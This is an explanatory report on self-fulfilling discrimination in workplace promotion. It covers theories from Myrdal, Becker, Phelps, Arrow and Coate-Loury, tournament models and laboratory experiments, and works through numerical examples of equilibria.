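# Self-fulfilling discrimination in promotion games: how expected odds shape effort

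## The game, the terms and the first theories, 1944–1973

Self-fulfilling discrimination is unequal treatment of two groups that lasts because people expect it. It can arise naturally in promotion at work. Workers in one group make less effort because they think their chances are poor. The employer learns to expect less of them and favours the other group, which confirms their belief. This can happen even if the groups are equally able and the employer dislikes neither. The subject belongs to labour economics and to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists developed its main ideas between 1944 and 1973, mostly while trying to explain why Black Americans and women earned less than white men.

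### Two workers, one promotion

An employer has one better job to fill and two workers, A and B, to choose from. The letters stand for groups that differ in a visible trait, such as sex or race, which in this game affects neither ability nor the cost of effort. Each worker chooses how much effort to make, for instance in learning the higher job. The employer then sees a result that reflects effort imperfectly, and promotes one of the two. If promotion is worth V to a worker, p is the chance of getting it and c is the cost of effort, the worker's payoff is pV − c. Effort is worth making when it raises p by more than c/V. How much it raises p depends on the rival's effort and on how the employer will interpret the result, so each person's sensible choice depends on what the others are likely to do.

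A person's best reply is the choice that serves them best, given what everyone else does. An equilibrium is a set of choices and beliefs in which everyone makes a best reply and the beliefs match the behaviour, so nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Many games, including this one, have more than one equilibrium.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose promotion is worth 100 and each worker chooses whether to study for the higher job. A worker who studies passes the employer's test with probability 0.8, and one who does not study passes with probability 0.2. In both groups, studying costs 10 for 40 percent of workers, 24 for another 40 percent and 50 for the remaining 20 percent. Only the worker knows their own cost. The employer wants to promote whichever candidate is more likely to have studied.

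Suppose the employer expects 80 percent of each group to study. The employer then promotes the worker with the better result and flips a coin if there is a tie. Studying raises the chance of passing by 0.6, and passing raises the chance of promotion by 0.5, so studying is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. Workers with a cost of 10 or 24 study and workers with a cost of 50 do not, so 80 percent study, as the employer expected.

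Now suppose the employer expects 80 percent of A workers to study and only 40 percent of B workers. When the results tie, the employer promotes A, who is more likely to have studied, so B wins only by passing when A fails. A fails 32 percent of the time, so studying is worth 0.6 × 0.32 × 100 = 19.2 to B. B workers with a cost of 24 therefore don't study, and only 40 percent of B workers do. An A worker who passes always gets the job, and one who fails still gets it if B also fails, which happens 56 percent of the time. Studying is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.44 × 100 = 26.4 to A. That is enough for A workers with a cost of 24 to study, so 80 percent of A workers do, and the employer's expectations are again correct.

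| | Employer expects 80% from both | Employer expects 80% from A, 40% from B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of studying, A / B | 30 / 30 | 26.4 / 19.2 |
| Share who study, A / B | 80% / 80% | 80% / 40% |
| Chance of promotion, A / B | 50% / 50% | 86% / 14% |

The left-hand column describes an impartial equilibrium, in which the two workers' chances of promotion would not change if they swapped labels and kept their test results. The right-hand column describes a discriminatory equilibrium, in which the chance of promotion at a given result depends on the label. A mirror-image equilibrium favours B. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect one rather than the other, and models in this field generally share this limit. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, concedes that economic theory explains little about which groups suffer discrimination or why some traits become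 salient. Most modellers leave these questions to historical explanation.

An equilibrium is stable if behaviour returns to it after a small change in beliefs or effort. The discriminatory equilibrium here is stable. If the employer came to expect 42 percent of B workers to study, A would still win the ties, B's incentives would not change, and the share who study would fall back to 40 percent. The impartial equilibrium is unstable, because if the employer's estimate for B slips from 80 to 79 percent, A wins every tie. Studying is then worth only 19.2 to B workers, and half of those who studied stop, which leaves the share at 40 percent, far below the employer's estimate. Much of this fragility comes from the test having only two grades, which makes ties common. With a finer test, a small shift in belief would change few promotions, and the impartial equilibrium could well survive it.

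### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

In *Discrimination and Workers' Expectations*, Filippin (2003) distinguishes direct from cumulative discrimination. Direct discrimination is different pay, promotion or job assignment for equally productive workers. Cumulative discrimination is different achievement for workers who started with the same ability and taste for work, even if their productivity has since changed. An employer who promotes fewer B workers because they produce less is not discriminating directly. But if they produce less because they reacted to bad prospects, it would be misleading to call the result equal treatment.

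Filippin calls a promotion rule a "fair contest" if it depends on output alone, so that swapping the workers' group labels would not change the result. Such a rule can still yield unequal outcomes, because B workers who make less effort will lose most fair contests. Filippin also distinguishes individual from group discrimination. An employer who judges a person partly by their group's average discriminates against (or in favour of) that person, even if the groups fare equally on average.

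In his lecture *Economic Discrimination against Women and Racial and Ethnic Minorities* (Cain 1984), Glen Cain, a labour economist at the University of Wisconsin, defined discrimination in two ways, as the gap in average income between majority and minority, and as the gap in average wages between majority and minority workers of equal productivity. The second definition requires a statistician to hold productivity constant, and Cain's rule was that nothing held constant may itself be a result of the discrimination being studied. A supervisor's rating breaks this rule. Schooling may break it too, because people who expect a smaller return from education may cut their education short. Effort in the promotion game breaks it for the same reason, so a study that compared only A and B workers who had studied equally hard would miss the damage that discrimination does through effort.

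### Myrdal's circle and Becker's tastes

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal described the feedback before anyone had modelled it. In *An American Dilemma*, a long study of race in the United States, Myrdal (1944) called it the "principle of cumulation", or the vicious circle. White prejudice and discrimination kept Black Americans' living standards, health and education low, and those low standards supported the prejudice. If prejudice fell a little for any reason, standards would rise and reduce prejudice further. Myrdal expected harsher discrimination to set off the same process in reverse. Filippin cites his remark that Black workers often felt their own efforts counted for less than white people's beliefs about Black people in general.

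Myrdal's circle links two social averages, but it does not explain individual decisions, such as why a worker would hold back or why an employer, with money at stake, would go along.

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) modeled the employer's side, with a quite different cause. Becker's employers dislike hiring Black workers and treat that dislike as a cost, d, on top of the wage. Suppose white workers earn 20 an hour and equally productive Black workers earn 18. An employer whose d is 4 sees a Black worker as costing 22 and hires only white workers, while an employer whose d is 1 sees a cost of 19 and hires only Black workers. The wage gap of 2 equals the highest d among the employers needed to give every Black worker a job.

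An employer without this prejudice, whose d is zero, gets the same work for 2 an hour less and so can undercut rivals and expand. As such firms grow, they bid up Black workers' wages until the wage gap closes. Cain (1984), in *The Economic Analysis of Labor Market Discrimination*, lists possible sources of such employers: some white employers may not be prejudiced, Black workers can set up firms, and investors who never meet the staff have little reason to care about their race. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1972 that Becker's model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain". Arrow (1971), in *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, had found that a related model correctly implied segregated workforces but wrongly implied equal wages.

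Becker did not accept this conclusion. According to Cain, he pointed out in 1968 that discrimination persisted in competitive economies, and he rejected the assumption that an efficient firm can grow indefinitely at constant cost. If capable managers are scarce, unprejudiced firms may never be large enough to employ everyone. Onuchic describes a later explanation, a 1995 model by Dan Black in which looking for work takes time. A few prejudiced employers make the search longer for Black workers, who then settle for less, and even unprejudiced firms take advantage by offering them lower wages. Competition therefore erodes Becker's wage gap under conditions that real labour markets only partly meet. More important for this report, expectations play no role in Becker's model. His employers know exactly how productive everyone is, and no one's beliefs are self-fulfilling.

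### Phelps: the group average as evidence

Edmund Phelps (1972) explained unequal treatment without assuming that employers dislike any group. In his model, the employer wants only to pay or promote people according to ability but cannot see ability directly. The employer sees a signal, such as a test score, which equals ability plus random noise, and also sees the person's group label. Using group membership to infer something unobserved about a person is called statistical discrimination.

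If ability and noise both follow normal distributions, the best estimate is a weighted average, which Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, write in essentially this form:

expected ability = k × (individual signal) + (1 − k) × (group mean), where k = var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(noise)).

With a perfect test, k is 1 and the group mean has no effect on the estimate. As the test becomes worthless, k falls close to 0 and everyone in the group gets nearly the same estimate.

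Suppose ability has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100 in both groups, but the test suits A better, so the noise has a variance of 25 for A workers and 100 for B workers. Phelps's followers usually have in mind a test that one group designed with its own members in view, or a barrier of language. Then k is 100/125 = 0.8 for A and 100/200 = 0.5 for B. Two workers who both score 70 get different estimates:

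- A: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66
- B: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60

The label lowers the strong B candidate's estimate by 6 points. At a score of 30 the label helps, giving B an estimate of 40 against 34 for A. These errors cancel over the whole group, and both groups average 50. Cain and Dennis Aigner objected in 1977 that this is not economic discrimination, since each group receives on average what it produces. Phelps's other case gives unequal averages because it assumes them. If the test is equally noisy for everyone (k = 0.5) and B's mean ability is 40, a B worker who scores 70 gets an estimate of 55, against 60 for an A worker with the same score. The employer's inference is correct, but the theory does not explain why the means differ.

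A less accurate signal can hurt B workers more in promotion than in pay. Estimates for A workers spread more widely around 50 (a standard deviation of 8.9, against 7.1 for B), so when many candidates compete for a few places, the highest estimates belong mostly to A workers. Fang and Moro report that Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch proved in 1996 that as the number of candidates per place grows, the chance that the group with the better signal fills every place approaches one. With one candidate from each group, as in the basic game, the odds stay even.

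Effort matters once workers can raise their own ability. A B worker who adds one point of real skill raises the employer's estimate by half a point on average, while an A worker raises it by 0.8. Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz showed in 1983 that if the cost of investment rises with its square, each group invests in proportion to its k. In the example, B workers would invest five-eighths as much as A workers. The groups would then differ in average skill because their incentives differ, but this gap still depends on the model's initial assumption that the test is noisier for B workers.

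### Arrow: two beliefs, both correct

Arrow removed that difference too. His *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971), a working paper published in 1973, shifted the explanation from employers' tastes to their beliefs. Fang and Moro reconstruct the argument as follows.

Firms have skilled and unskilled jobs. Anyone can do the unskilled job, which pays w_u. The skilled job needs a skill that workers must acquire beforehand, at a cost that varies from person to person but has the same distribution, G, in both groups. An employer cannot see who has the skill and must spend r per worker to find out. A worker from group j earns w_j if found to be skilled and nothing if found to be unskilled.

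Let π_j be the share of group j that employers believe to be skilled, and let f be what a skilled worker produces. Competition among firms drives profit to zero, so the cost of testing one worker must equal the expected gain from doing so:

r = π_j (f − w_j), which gives w_j = f − r/π_j.

The lower the believed share, the more tests a firm pays for to find each skilled worker, and the less it can offer the ones it finds. Workers invest if their cost is below the gain, w_j − w_u. The share who invest is then G(w_j − w_u), and an equilibrium requires the belief to match it:

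π_j = G(w_j − w_u).

This equation can have several solutions. Let r = 12 and, for simplicity, fix f = 100 and w_u = 40 (in Arrow's version, f and w_u vary with the number of workers in each job). In both groups, the skill costs 10 for 30 percent of workers, 35 for 50 percent and 70 for the other 20 percent.

If employers believe that 80 percent of A workers are skilled, they pay 100 − 12/0.8 = 85. The gain from investing is then 45, so everyone with a cost of 10 or 35 invests, and 80 percent become skilled. If employers believe that 30 percent of B workers are skilled, they pay 100 − 12/0.3 = 60. The gain is then 20, so only those with a cost of 10 invest, and 30 percent become skilled. The groups are identical, yet employers' different beliefs about them both prove correct. Both outcomes are stable. A third equilibrium, at 48 percent, is a tipping point. The gain there is exactly 35, so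 workers with a cost of 35 are indifferent to investing. A belief slightly above 48 percent leads to the 80 percent outcome, and a belief slightly below it leads to the 30 percent outcome.

Filippin classifies this outcome as cumulative discrimination without direct discrimination, because the groups began equal and ended up with different productivity. That is right for the group averages, but a skilled B worker earns 60 while a skilled A worker earns 85, even though both produce 100.

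Writers often cite Phelps and Arrow together, and in both theories a rational employer treats group labels as information. The theories differ on why the labels are informative. In Phelps's theory, the groups already differ in average ability or in the quality of their signals before anyone forms a belief. A test that worked equally well for both groups would remove the difference in signal quality. Arrow's theory has the employer's belief create the difference between the groups. If employers held the same belief about B as about A for long enough for workers to respond, the groups would become indistinguishable. Fang and Moro describe the inequality as a coordination failure in which B workers and employers are stuck in a poor equilibrium when a better one is available to them both. They also stress that the groups in such a model barely interact. With f and w_u fixed, each group's outcome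 is independent of the other's, so B could move to the better equilibrium without making A worse off.

Fang and Moro point out a flaw in Arrow's version. An unskilled worker who takes the skilled job fails the test and earns nothing, while the unskilled job pays w_u for certain, so no unskilled worker should apply. Every applicant would then be skilled, and employers would have no reason to consult the group average. Twenty years after Arrow, Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury repaired the model with fixed wages and an imperfect test, and the logic of the two beliefs still holds in their version.

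### Cain's two objections

Cain doubted that such equilibria would last. He argued in his survey that employers can reduce their uncertainty cheaply by watching people work. A worker who knows his own ability can also offer to start on low pay for a trial period and earn more once he has proved himself. Cain was criticising models of signalling and Lundberg and Startz, but his argument applies equally to Arrow's r, the cost of finding out. In the example above, the poor equilibrium for B exists only while r is above 7.5. If a trial period reduced the cost to 4, employers who believed that 30 percent of B workers were skilled would still pay about 87. The gain would be about 47, so workers with a cost of 35 would invest, and the employers' pessimistic belief would turn out to be wrong.

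The objection is serious, but whether it succeeds depends on how much a trial costs. Cain himself conceded that rigid career tracks for new staff could defeat it, and that readers might not find trial periods realistic. The objection is also harder to sustain when the employer is unsure about effort. A trial reveals skill that a worker already has, but, as Filippin would reply, a worker who expects to lose the promotion anyway may not try hard during the trial.

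Cain's other objection is that if a favourable push would start an upward spiral that benefits both the minority and its employers, it is hard to see why the minority would not quickly provide the push itself. He directed this at Myrdal's vicious circle, and he made a similar complaint about Arrow and about Michael Piore, who had argued that bad first jobs breed habits that keep workers in bad jobs. In each theory, people seem to keep acting against their own plain interest.

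This is mistaken as a claim about individuals. A B worker with a cost of 35 who invests alone gains only 20, a net loss of 15, because one person's skill does not change employers' opinion of the group. To pass the tipping point of 48 percent, more than 18 in every 100 B workers would have to invest at a loss, at about the same time, and wait for employers to notice. A small community with trusted leaders might manage that, but it would be much harder for a group as large and scattered as women, or Black workers across the United States. A single employer also has little reason to pay for the investment, since rival firms could hire the newly skilled workers. When workers compete for one promotion, A workers have a reason to oppose the recovery, which in the test example would cut their chance of promotion from 86 percent to 50 percent.

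## Promotion as a contest, 1981–1992

Unlike workers acquiring skills in Arrow's model, candidates for promotion compete directly, so one worker's success is another's failure. In the 1980s labour economists began to model promotion as a tournament, in which a fixed prize goes to the candidate who performs best relative to the others. In the standard version, a worker who knows that the odds are unfavourable may work exactly as hard as the favoured rival, which is awkward for the theory of self-fulfilling discrimination.

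### The tournament

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, tried to explain why firms pay by rank. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, which a change in skill can't explain. They proposed that the president's salary is a prize that mainly motivates the people still competing for it. Paying by rank can also be cheaper than paying by output, because employers can often tell who did better more easily than they can measure how much each person produced.

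In their model, two workers each choose an effort e at a cost C(e). (Lazear and Rosen interpret effort as investment in skill over a working life, but the mathematics is the same.) Each worker's output is effort plus luck, which averages zero and has the same distribution for both. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other W₂.

A wins if A's lead in effort is larger than B's lead in luck. Let G be the cumulative distribution of that difference in luck, and g its density. A's chance of winning is then G(e_A − e_B), and A's expected payoff is

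W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) × G(e_A − e_B) − C(e_A).

A little more effort raises A's chance at the rate g(e_A − e_B), so A adds effort until the gain equals the marginal cost:

(W₁ − W₂) × g(e_A − e_B) = C′(e_A).

B faces the same condition with C′(e_B) on the right. If the two have the same costs, they choose the same effort, and the condition becomes

C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

Workers choose effort so that its marginal cost equals the prize gap times g(0), the density of relative luck at zero, which measures how likely a very close finish is. The more luck matters, the rarer close finishes are, and the larger the prize gap must be to produce the same effort. The level of pay affects only whether workers enter the contest.

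Lazear and Rosen conclude, however, that contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part. If output reflected effort almost perfectly, each worker would want to do slightly more than the other until one was better off giving up, and then the other could relax.

Suppose the prize gap is 1, the cost of effort is e²/2 and the difference in luck is a standard normal variable. Marginal cost is then e, and g(0) is 0.399, so each worker chooses an effort of about 0.40. Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.42, which is half the prize gap minus 0.08 for the effort.

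### Unfair contests and uneven ones

O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1984) distinguished uneven contests from unfair ones in *Economic Contests*. A contest is uneven if the workers differ, for instance because one finds effort harder. It is unfair if the rule favours one of them, so that two equally able people who work equally hard have different chances of winning. Their examples of unfair contests are discrimination, nepotism and affirmative action. A worker who can study for the higher job only after the children are asleep is in an uneven contest, even if the employer judges everyone by the same standard.

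A contest can also become lopsided partway through. O'Keeffe and colleagues describe a two-quarter sales competition in which the firm posts the standings after the first quarter. Everyone starts under the same rule, but the leader enters the second quarter with a head start.

### Why a head start lowers both workers' effort

Suppose that the employer adds a bonus h to A's output before comparing the two, and that both workers know it. A now wins with probability G(e_A − e_B + h). With a prize gap of 1, the two conditions are

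g(e_A − e_B + h) = C′(e_A) and g(e_A − e_B + h) = C′(e_B).

The left-hand sides are identical, so workers with the same costs still choose the same effort, which now satisfies C′(e) = g(h). In the worked example, a head start of 1 reduces both efforts from 0.40 to 0.24, because the standard normal density is 0.242 at 1. The chances of winning become 84 percent for A and 16 percent for B.

Extra effort changes the result only when the contest would otherwise be almost a tie, and a near-tie for A is also a near-tie for B. If A has a head start of 1, a near-tie happens only when luck favours B by about 1, which is less common than equal luck. The head start therefore reduces both workers' incentive to try by the same amount. B is less likely to win, but incentives depend on how much effort can change the odds, and that is the same for both workers.

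A lower probability of winning does not imply a lower marginal benefit of effort, although the usual argument about discouragement assumes that it does. In that argument, as Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) summarise it in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, the weaker player is less likely to win, so has a lower marginal benefit of effort and works less, after which the stronger player can relax too. In the standard tournament, neither worker cuts effort first and causes the other to follow.

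The head start also raises A's expected payoff from 0.42 to 0.81 and lowers B's from 0.42 to 0.13. Their combined payoff rises from 0.84 to 0.94 because the prize is the same and they exert less effort. The employer loses output, and would have to raise the prize gap by about 65 percent to bring effort back to 0.40.

O'Keeffe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a firm in a competitive market. An owner can favour whomever he likes and still get efficient effort from everyone, but he needs a wider prize gap and must offer enough to attract the workers he disfavours. He then pays for the favouritism out of profits, and no worker suffers. Disfavoured workers do suffer, however, if every employer runs the same unfair contest, because they have no fairer employer to turn to.

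The equal-effort result rules out a seemingly obvious step in self-fulfilling discrimination, in which a head start creates a gap in effort that then justifies the head start. An employer who favors A and then compares how hard A and B work will find no difference, and so no reason to favor A. If the employer drops the head start, both workers return to 0.40. With a fixed rule and equal costs, this example has only one equilibrium. The tournament can describe the effects of a bias that comes from elsewhere, such as Becker's tastes, but it cannot explain how discrimination becomes self-fulfilling.

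In the two-worker example at the start of the report, unequal odds did produce unequal incentives, because the test had only two grades. When A wins all ties, passing helps A only if B passes, and it helps B only if A fails, and these events have different probabilities. When output is finely graded, a little more of it helps either worker only in a near-tie, which is equally likely for both.

### What makes efforts diverge

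The simplest addition is to make effort cost B twice as much as A at every level. B then exerts half as much effort as A, because a little more effort still raises each one's chance of winning by the same amount. In the worked example, A chooses 0.39 and B 0.20. B still wins 42 percent of the time, far more often than under the head start, where the two exert equal effort but the odds are very uneven. The odds therefore can't be inferred from the gap in effort alone.

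The effect on effort also depends on the form of the bias. Drugov and Ryvkin call the equal-effort result a "knife-edge case" and give examples of contests in which a bias pushes the two efforts in opposite directions. In one, the rule multiplies the favoured player's effort and shrinks the other's. If the employer counts each unit of A's effort as 1.5 units and each unit of B's as two-thirds of a unit, with luck normally distributed as in the worked example, A chooses an effort of 0.50 and B chooses 0.22. A manager who adds five points to every man's rating creates the kind of bias that leaves the two efforts equal. Giving women less credit for each piece of good work is instead a bias of the multiplying kind, and it reduces their incentive to do that work.

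| Contest (prize gap 1, standard normal luck) | A's effort | B's effort | Chance of winning, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, same costs | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% / 50% |
| Head start of 1 for A | 0.24 | 0.24 | 84% / 16% |
| B's costs doubled | 0.39 | 0.20 | 58% / 42% |
| A's effort counts 1.5 times, B's two-thirds | 0.50 | 0.22 | 73% / 27% |

A bias can lead the favoured worker to put in less effort than the other. Drugov and Ryvkin include a lottery contest, in which a worker's chance of winning equals his or her share of the total effort. With a prize of 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, each worker chooses 0.25. If the employer credits A with an extra 0.1 units of effort, A cuts effort by the same amount, to 0.15, while B stays at 0.25, and each still wins half the time.

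B may also stop trying altogether. The marginal conditions above show whether a worker gains from slightly more or slightly less effort, but a worker may also compare serious effort with none. O'Keeffe and colleagues assume that a worker who makes only the minimum effort never wins. Serious effort is then worthwhile only if its whole cost is less than the chance of winning times the prize gap. In their numerical example, efficient effort costs 1, so a fair contest needs a prize gap above 2. If an unfair rule cut one worker's chance to 25 percent, the gap would have to exceed 4. At a gap of 3, the favoured worker would still compete and the other would quit. This never happens in the normal example, where the first bit of effort has almost no cost and always has some chance of changing the result. It is more likely when competing requires a large outlay at the start, such as a degree or a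 move to another city.

Efforts can also diverge if the workers hold different beliefs about the employer, as when Filippin's minority workers expect a bias that other workers do not. They can also diverge if the promotion rule depends on how much effort the employer expects from each group. These two conditions matter most for the rest of the subject because they allow an expectation to create the difference that confirms it.

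### Schotter and Weigelt's experiments

Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt tested the theory in the laboratory at New York University. In *Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws, and Affirmative Action* (1992), they examined how effort changes when an employer removes a bias, and when it gives a head start to people with higher costs. *Male and Female Effort Levels* (Guennewig, 1994), a master's thesis that repeated part of the work, describes the procedure in detail.

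Students sat in one room in anonymous pairs. In each of 20 rounds, a student chose a "decision number" between 0 and 100, which stood for effort and had a cost that rose with its square. The student then opened an envelope containing a random number, which stood for luck, and added it to the decision number. The higher total in the pair earned the higher payment. The instructions avoided words such as "winner" and "prize" so that students would respond to the money rather than the pleasure of winning.

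Of the seven experiments, one was a symmetric baseline. In two unfair experiments, one member of each pair had to beat the other by more than 25 or 45 to get the higher payment. In two uneven experiments, one member's costs were a multiple of the other's. The last two represented affirmative action by combining unequal costs with a head start of 25 or 45.

In the baseline, the predicted effort was 73.75 and the students averaged 77.9, not a significant difference. With a handicap of 25, the prediction fell to 58.39 for both members of the pair. According to Guennewig, the disadvantaged students averaged 58.65, almost exactly as predicted, but the advantaged students averaged 74.5, only slightly below the baseline average.

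The theory predicted equal effort, but a gap of 16 points arose because the favoured students worked almost as hard as in a fair contest. The disadvantaged students cut their effort by no more than the theory predicted, contrary to the usual story of discouragement. The gap also worsened their odds. With luck drawn evenly from −60 to 60, as in Guennewig's version, equal efforts would have given a disadvantaged student a 31 percent chance of the higher payment. At the average efforts Guennewig reports, the chance is about 22 percent. An employer who watched these students would see the favoured group working harder, and might take that as a reason to favour it.

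The evidence for this gap is thin. The figure of 58.65 also appears in Guennewig's results for the advantaged men in one of her sessions, so she may have copied it into the wrong place. Her replication did not find the same pattern. In a 20-round session with ten students and a handicap of 25, average effort was about 59 for the advantaged and 56 for the disadvantaged. In a ten-round session with eight students, the disadvantaged worked much harder than the advantaged, averaging 59 against 34, largely because two disadvantaged men averaged 84. Guennewig concluded that discrimination reduces women's effort more than men's, but only five women took part in her two unfair sessions.

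*Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) offers some experimental evidence for the gap. In lottery contests between people of different ability, subjects invested less against a stronger opponent than against an equal, but just as much against a weaker one. March and Sahm suggest that people dislike disappointment, which gives those who expect to win a reason to keep working. Their contests were uneven but not unfair, so the parallel is loose. However, Guennewig cites a 1987 study by Clive Bull in which disadvantaged subjects in uneven tournaments worked harder than theory predicted.

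In this setting, an equal-opportunity law removes the handicap. Schotter and Weigelt found that this raised everyone's effort, and therefore the profits of whoever ran the tournament. It also benefited the disadvantaged, even though they had to work harder. With the payments in Guennewig's version (2.04 for the higher total and 0.86 for the lower), the theory predicts that removing a handicap of 25 raises a disadvantaged student's expected payment by 0.22 a round and their effort costs by 0.14. The formerly favoured student loses 0.22 in expected payment and also pays 0.14 more for effort.

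Affirmative action, which gave the high-cost students a head start, also benefited this disadvantaged group. It significantly increased effort and profits when their cost disadvantage was severe, but reduced both when it was slight.

The increase fits the theory well. A head start that offsets higher costs makes close finishes more common and can also bring back a worker who had not found competing worthwhile. The decrease is harder to explain. If both workers are still competing, the standard tournament model predicts lower effort only when the head start is so generous that it favours its recipient by more than the other worker was favoured before. Lazear and Rosen had already found a similar limit in their model. When everyone knows who is more able and firms compete for workers, the less able worker receives a head start equal to about half the difference in output, so the more able worker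 remains the favourite.

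## Two self-fulfilling standards for identical groups: the Coate–Loury model, 1993

A head start in the standard tournament lowers both workers' effort equally, so it never creates the difference in effort that would justify it. Economists made more progress with screening models, in which an employer judges each candidate by an imperfect signal of whether they are qualified and can promote everyone who looks good enough. A group's reputation affects the score its members need, which affects whether they find it worth becoming qualified.

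### A noisier test and a single outcome

Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, added training to Phelps's model. A worker's productivity is a + bX, where a is natural ability, X is the amount of training and b is what each unit of training adds. Training costs cX²/2. An extra unit raises expected pay by b × k, where k is again the weight that the employer gives to the worker's own score, and workers train until this equals the marginal cost, cX:

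X = (b/c) × k.

B workers train less because their noisier test gives them a lower k, but the equation has only one solution for each group. If employers became too pessimistic about how much B workers train, they would pay every B worker less by the same amount, whether or not that worker had trained. The reward for an extra unit would still be b × k, so B workers would train as much as before. Employers would then discover their mistake, so pessimism can't be self-fulfilling in this model.

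The outcome is still wasteful. With b = c = 1 and the values of k in the Phelps example, A workers choose 0.8 units of training and B workers 0.5. The last unit of training costs more for A workers than for B workers, so the same total amount of training would cost less if A workers trained a little less and B workers a little more. Fang and Moro report that a ban on using group labels generally raises efficiency in this model. Lundberg and Startz warned against generalising, because when information is incomplete, using more information may or may not raise welfare.

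### How a reputation sets the standard

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, found that two groups given the same test could still end up with different skills. In their model, an employer decides which of its many workers to promote to a more demanding job. Every worker wants the job, which is worth w. The employer gains x_q by promoting a qualified worker and loses x_u by promoting an unqualified one.

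Coate and Loury assume that everyone in the better job earns the same, whichever group they belong to. They chose this assumption because unequal pay for the same job is flagrantly illegal and fairly easy to detect, while unequal promotion is harder to prove. It also removes the flaw in Arrow's version. An unqualified worker who is promoted earns the full wage, so unqualified workers do apply, and the employer has to guess who is qualified.

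Workers become qualified by investing in advance, for instance by studying hard or learning good work habits. The cost of investing varies among workers, and G(c) is the share whose cost is c or less. The employer can't see who has invested, but sees a score between 0 and 1 from a test, an interview or a period of observation. The probability of scoring s or less is F_q(s) for a qualified worker and F_u(s) for an unqualified one. High scores are relatively more common among the qualified. G, F_q and F_u are the same for groups A and B.

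Let p be the share of a group that the employer believes to be qualified. For a worker with score θ, Bayes' rule gives the chance of being qualified as

q = p f_q(θ) / [p f_q(θ) + (1 − p) f_u(θ)],

where f_q and f_u are the densities of the scores. Promotion pays if q × x_q is at least (1 − q) × x_u. Since q rises with the score, the employer's best rule is to promote everyone who scores at least some minimum, s(p). This is the group's standard. The better the group's reputation, the less evidence the employer needs from any one member, and the lower the standard.

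A worker who faces standard s wins promotion with probability 1 − F_q(s) after investing and 1 − F_u(s) otherwise. The gain from investing is therefore w[F_u(s) − F_q(s)], and everyone with a lower cost than this invests. In equilibrium the share who invest must match the employer's belief:

p = G(w[F_u(s(p)) − F_q(s(p))]).

Several values of p can satisfy this equation because the gain from investing first rises and then falls as the standard becomes stricter. Investing is pointless if the employer promotes everybody or nobody. The gain peaks when the standard is set at the score that qualified and unqualified workers are equally likely to get. When the standard is stricter than that, a better reputation lowers it, which makes investing more worthwhile and so improves the reputation further.

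If investing always costs something, p = 0 is a solution. Coate and Loury prove that at least two more exist if, at some standard, the share of workers who invest exceeds the share the employer would have to believe invests to choose that standard. A large enough w, or a large enough ratio of x_q to x_u, guarantees this. The equation applies to each group separately, so A can be at a high solution and B at a low one. Coate and Loury call an equilibrium discriminatory if the employer's beliefs about the two groups differ. Without a quota, different beliefs lead to different standards, so a B worker needs a higher score than an A worker to win the same promotion.

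Like Arrow's model, this one explains why an old difference between groups can last, but not how it began. If employers adjust their belief about each group every period to match the share of its members who invested in the previous period, a group that starts with a poor reputation can settle at a low solution while an identical group with a better start settles at a high one.

### A test with two grades

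Suppose workers who invest pass a test 90 percent of the time and the others pass 40 percent. The employer gains 1 from promoting a qualified worker and loses 1.5 from promoting an unqualified one, so promoting a worker is worthwhile if the worker is at least 60 percent likely to be qualified. Promotion is worth 1 to the worker. In both groups, the cost of investing is spread evenly between 0 and 5/7, or about 0.71.

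If the employer promotes everyone who passes and only them, investing raises a worker's chance of promotion by 0.5. Workers with a cost below 0.5 invest, and they make up 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 70 percent of the group. Out of 100 workers, 75 pass, of whom 63 invested and 12 did not. A worker who passes has an 84 percent chance of being qualified, and one who fails has a 28 percent chance, so the employer is right to promote only those who pass.

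If the employer believes that nobody has invested, it attributes a pass to luck and promotes nobody. Workers then have no reason to invest, so this belief is correct too.

In the remaining equilibrium, 40 percent of workers are qualified. A worker who passes then has exactly a 60 percent chance of being qualified, so the employer is indifferent to promoting such workers. If the employer promotes four-sevenths of them, the gain from investing is 0.5 × 4/7 = 2/7, and 40 percent of workers have an investment cost below that. This equilibrium is a tipping point, because an employer who expects 41 percent promotes everyone who passes, which raises the share to 70 percent, while one who expects 39 percent promotes nobody, and the share falls to zero.

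A discriminatory equilibrium therefore exists in which 70 percent of A workers invest and no B workers do. It is stable because a slightly better opinion of B would not persuade the employer to promote any B workers. This case is extreme. With finer grades or different costs, a small share of the disfavoured group can still invest in equilibrium.

| | Nobody invests | Tipping point | Good equilibrium |
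|---|---|---|---|
| Share who invest | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Workers the employer promotes | None | 4/7 of those who pass | All who pass |
| Promotion rate | 0% | 34% | 75% |
| Employer's profit per worker | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Average worker's payoff, after costs | 0 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

### Why employers put up with it

The employer makes 0.45 on each A worker (0.63 × 1 − 0.12 × 1.5) and nothing on each B worker, so discrimination costs the employer money. Coate and Loury show that discrimination is costly to the employer whenever the equation has several solutions. When more of a group invest, its members face a lower standard and the employer chooses from a better pool, so both sides gain. Onuchic cites such coordination failures to answer the charge that economic theory justifies discrimination as efficient.

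A single employer still can't fix the problem, because workers in the model invest before they know which employer they will meet. If one employer in a hundred began to promote B workers who passed its test, the gain from investing would be only 0.005, and about 0.7 percent of B workers would invest. More than 98 percent of the B workers who passed would be unqualified. The employer would lose money on them and return to its old policy.

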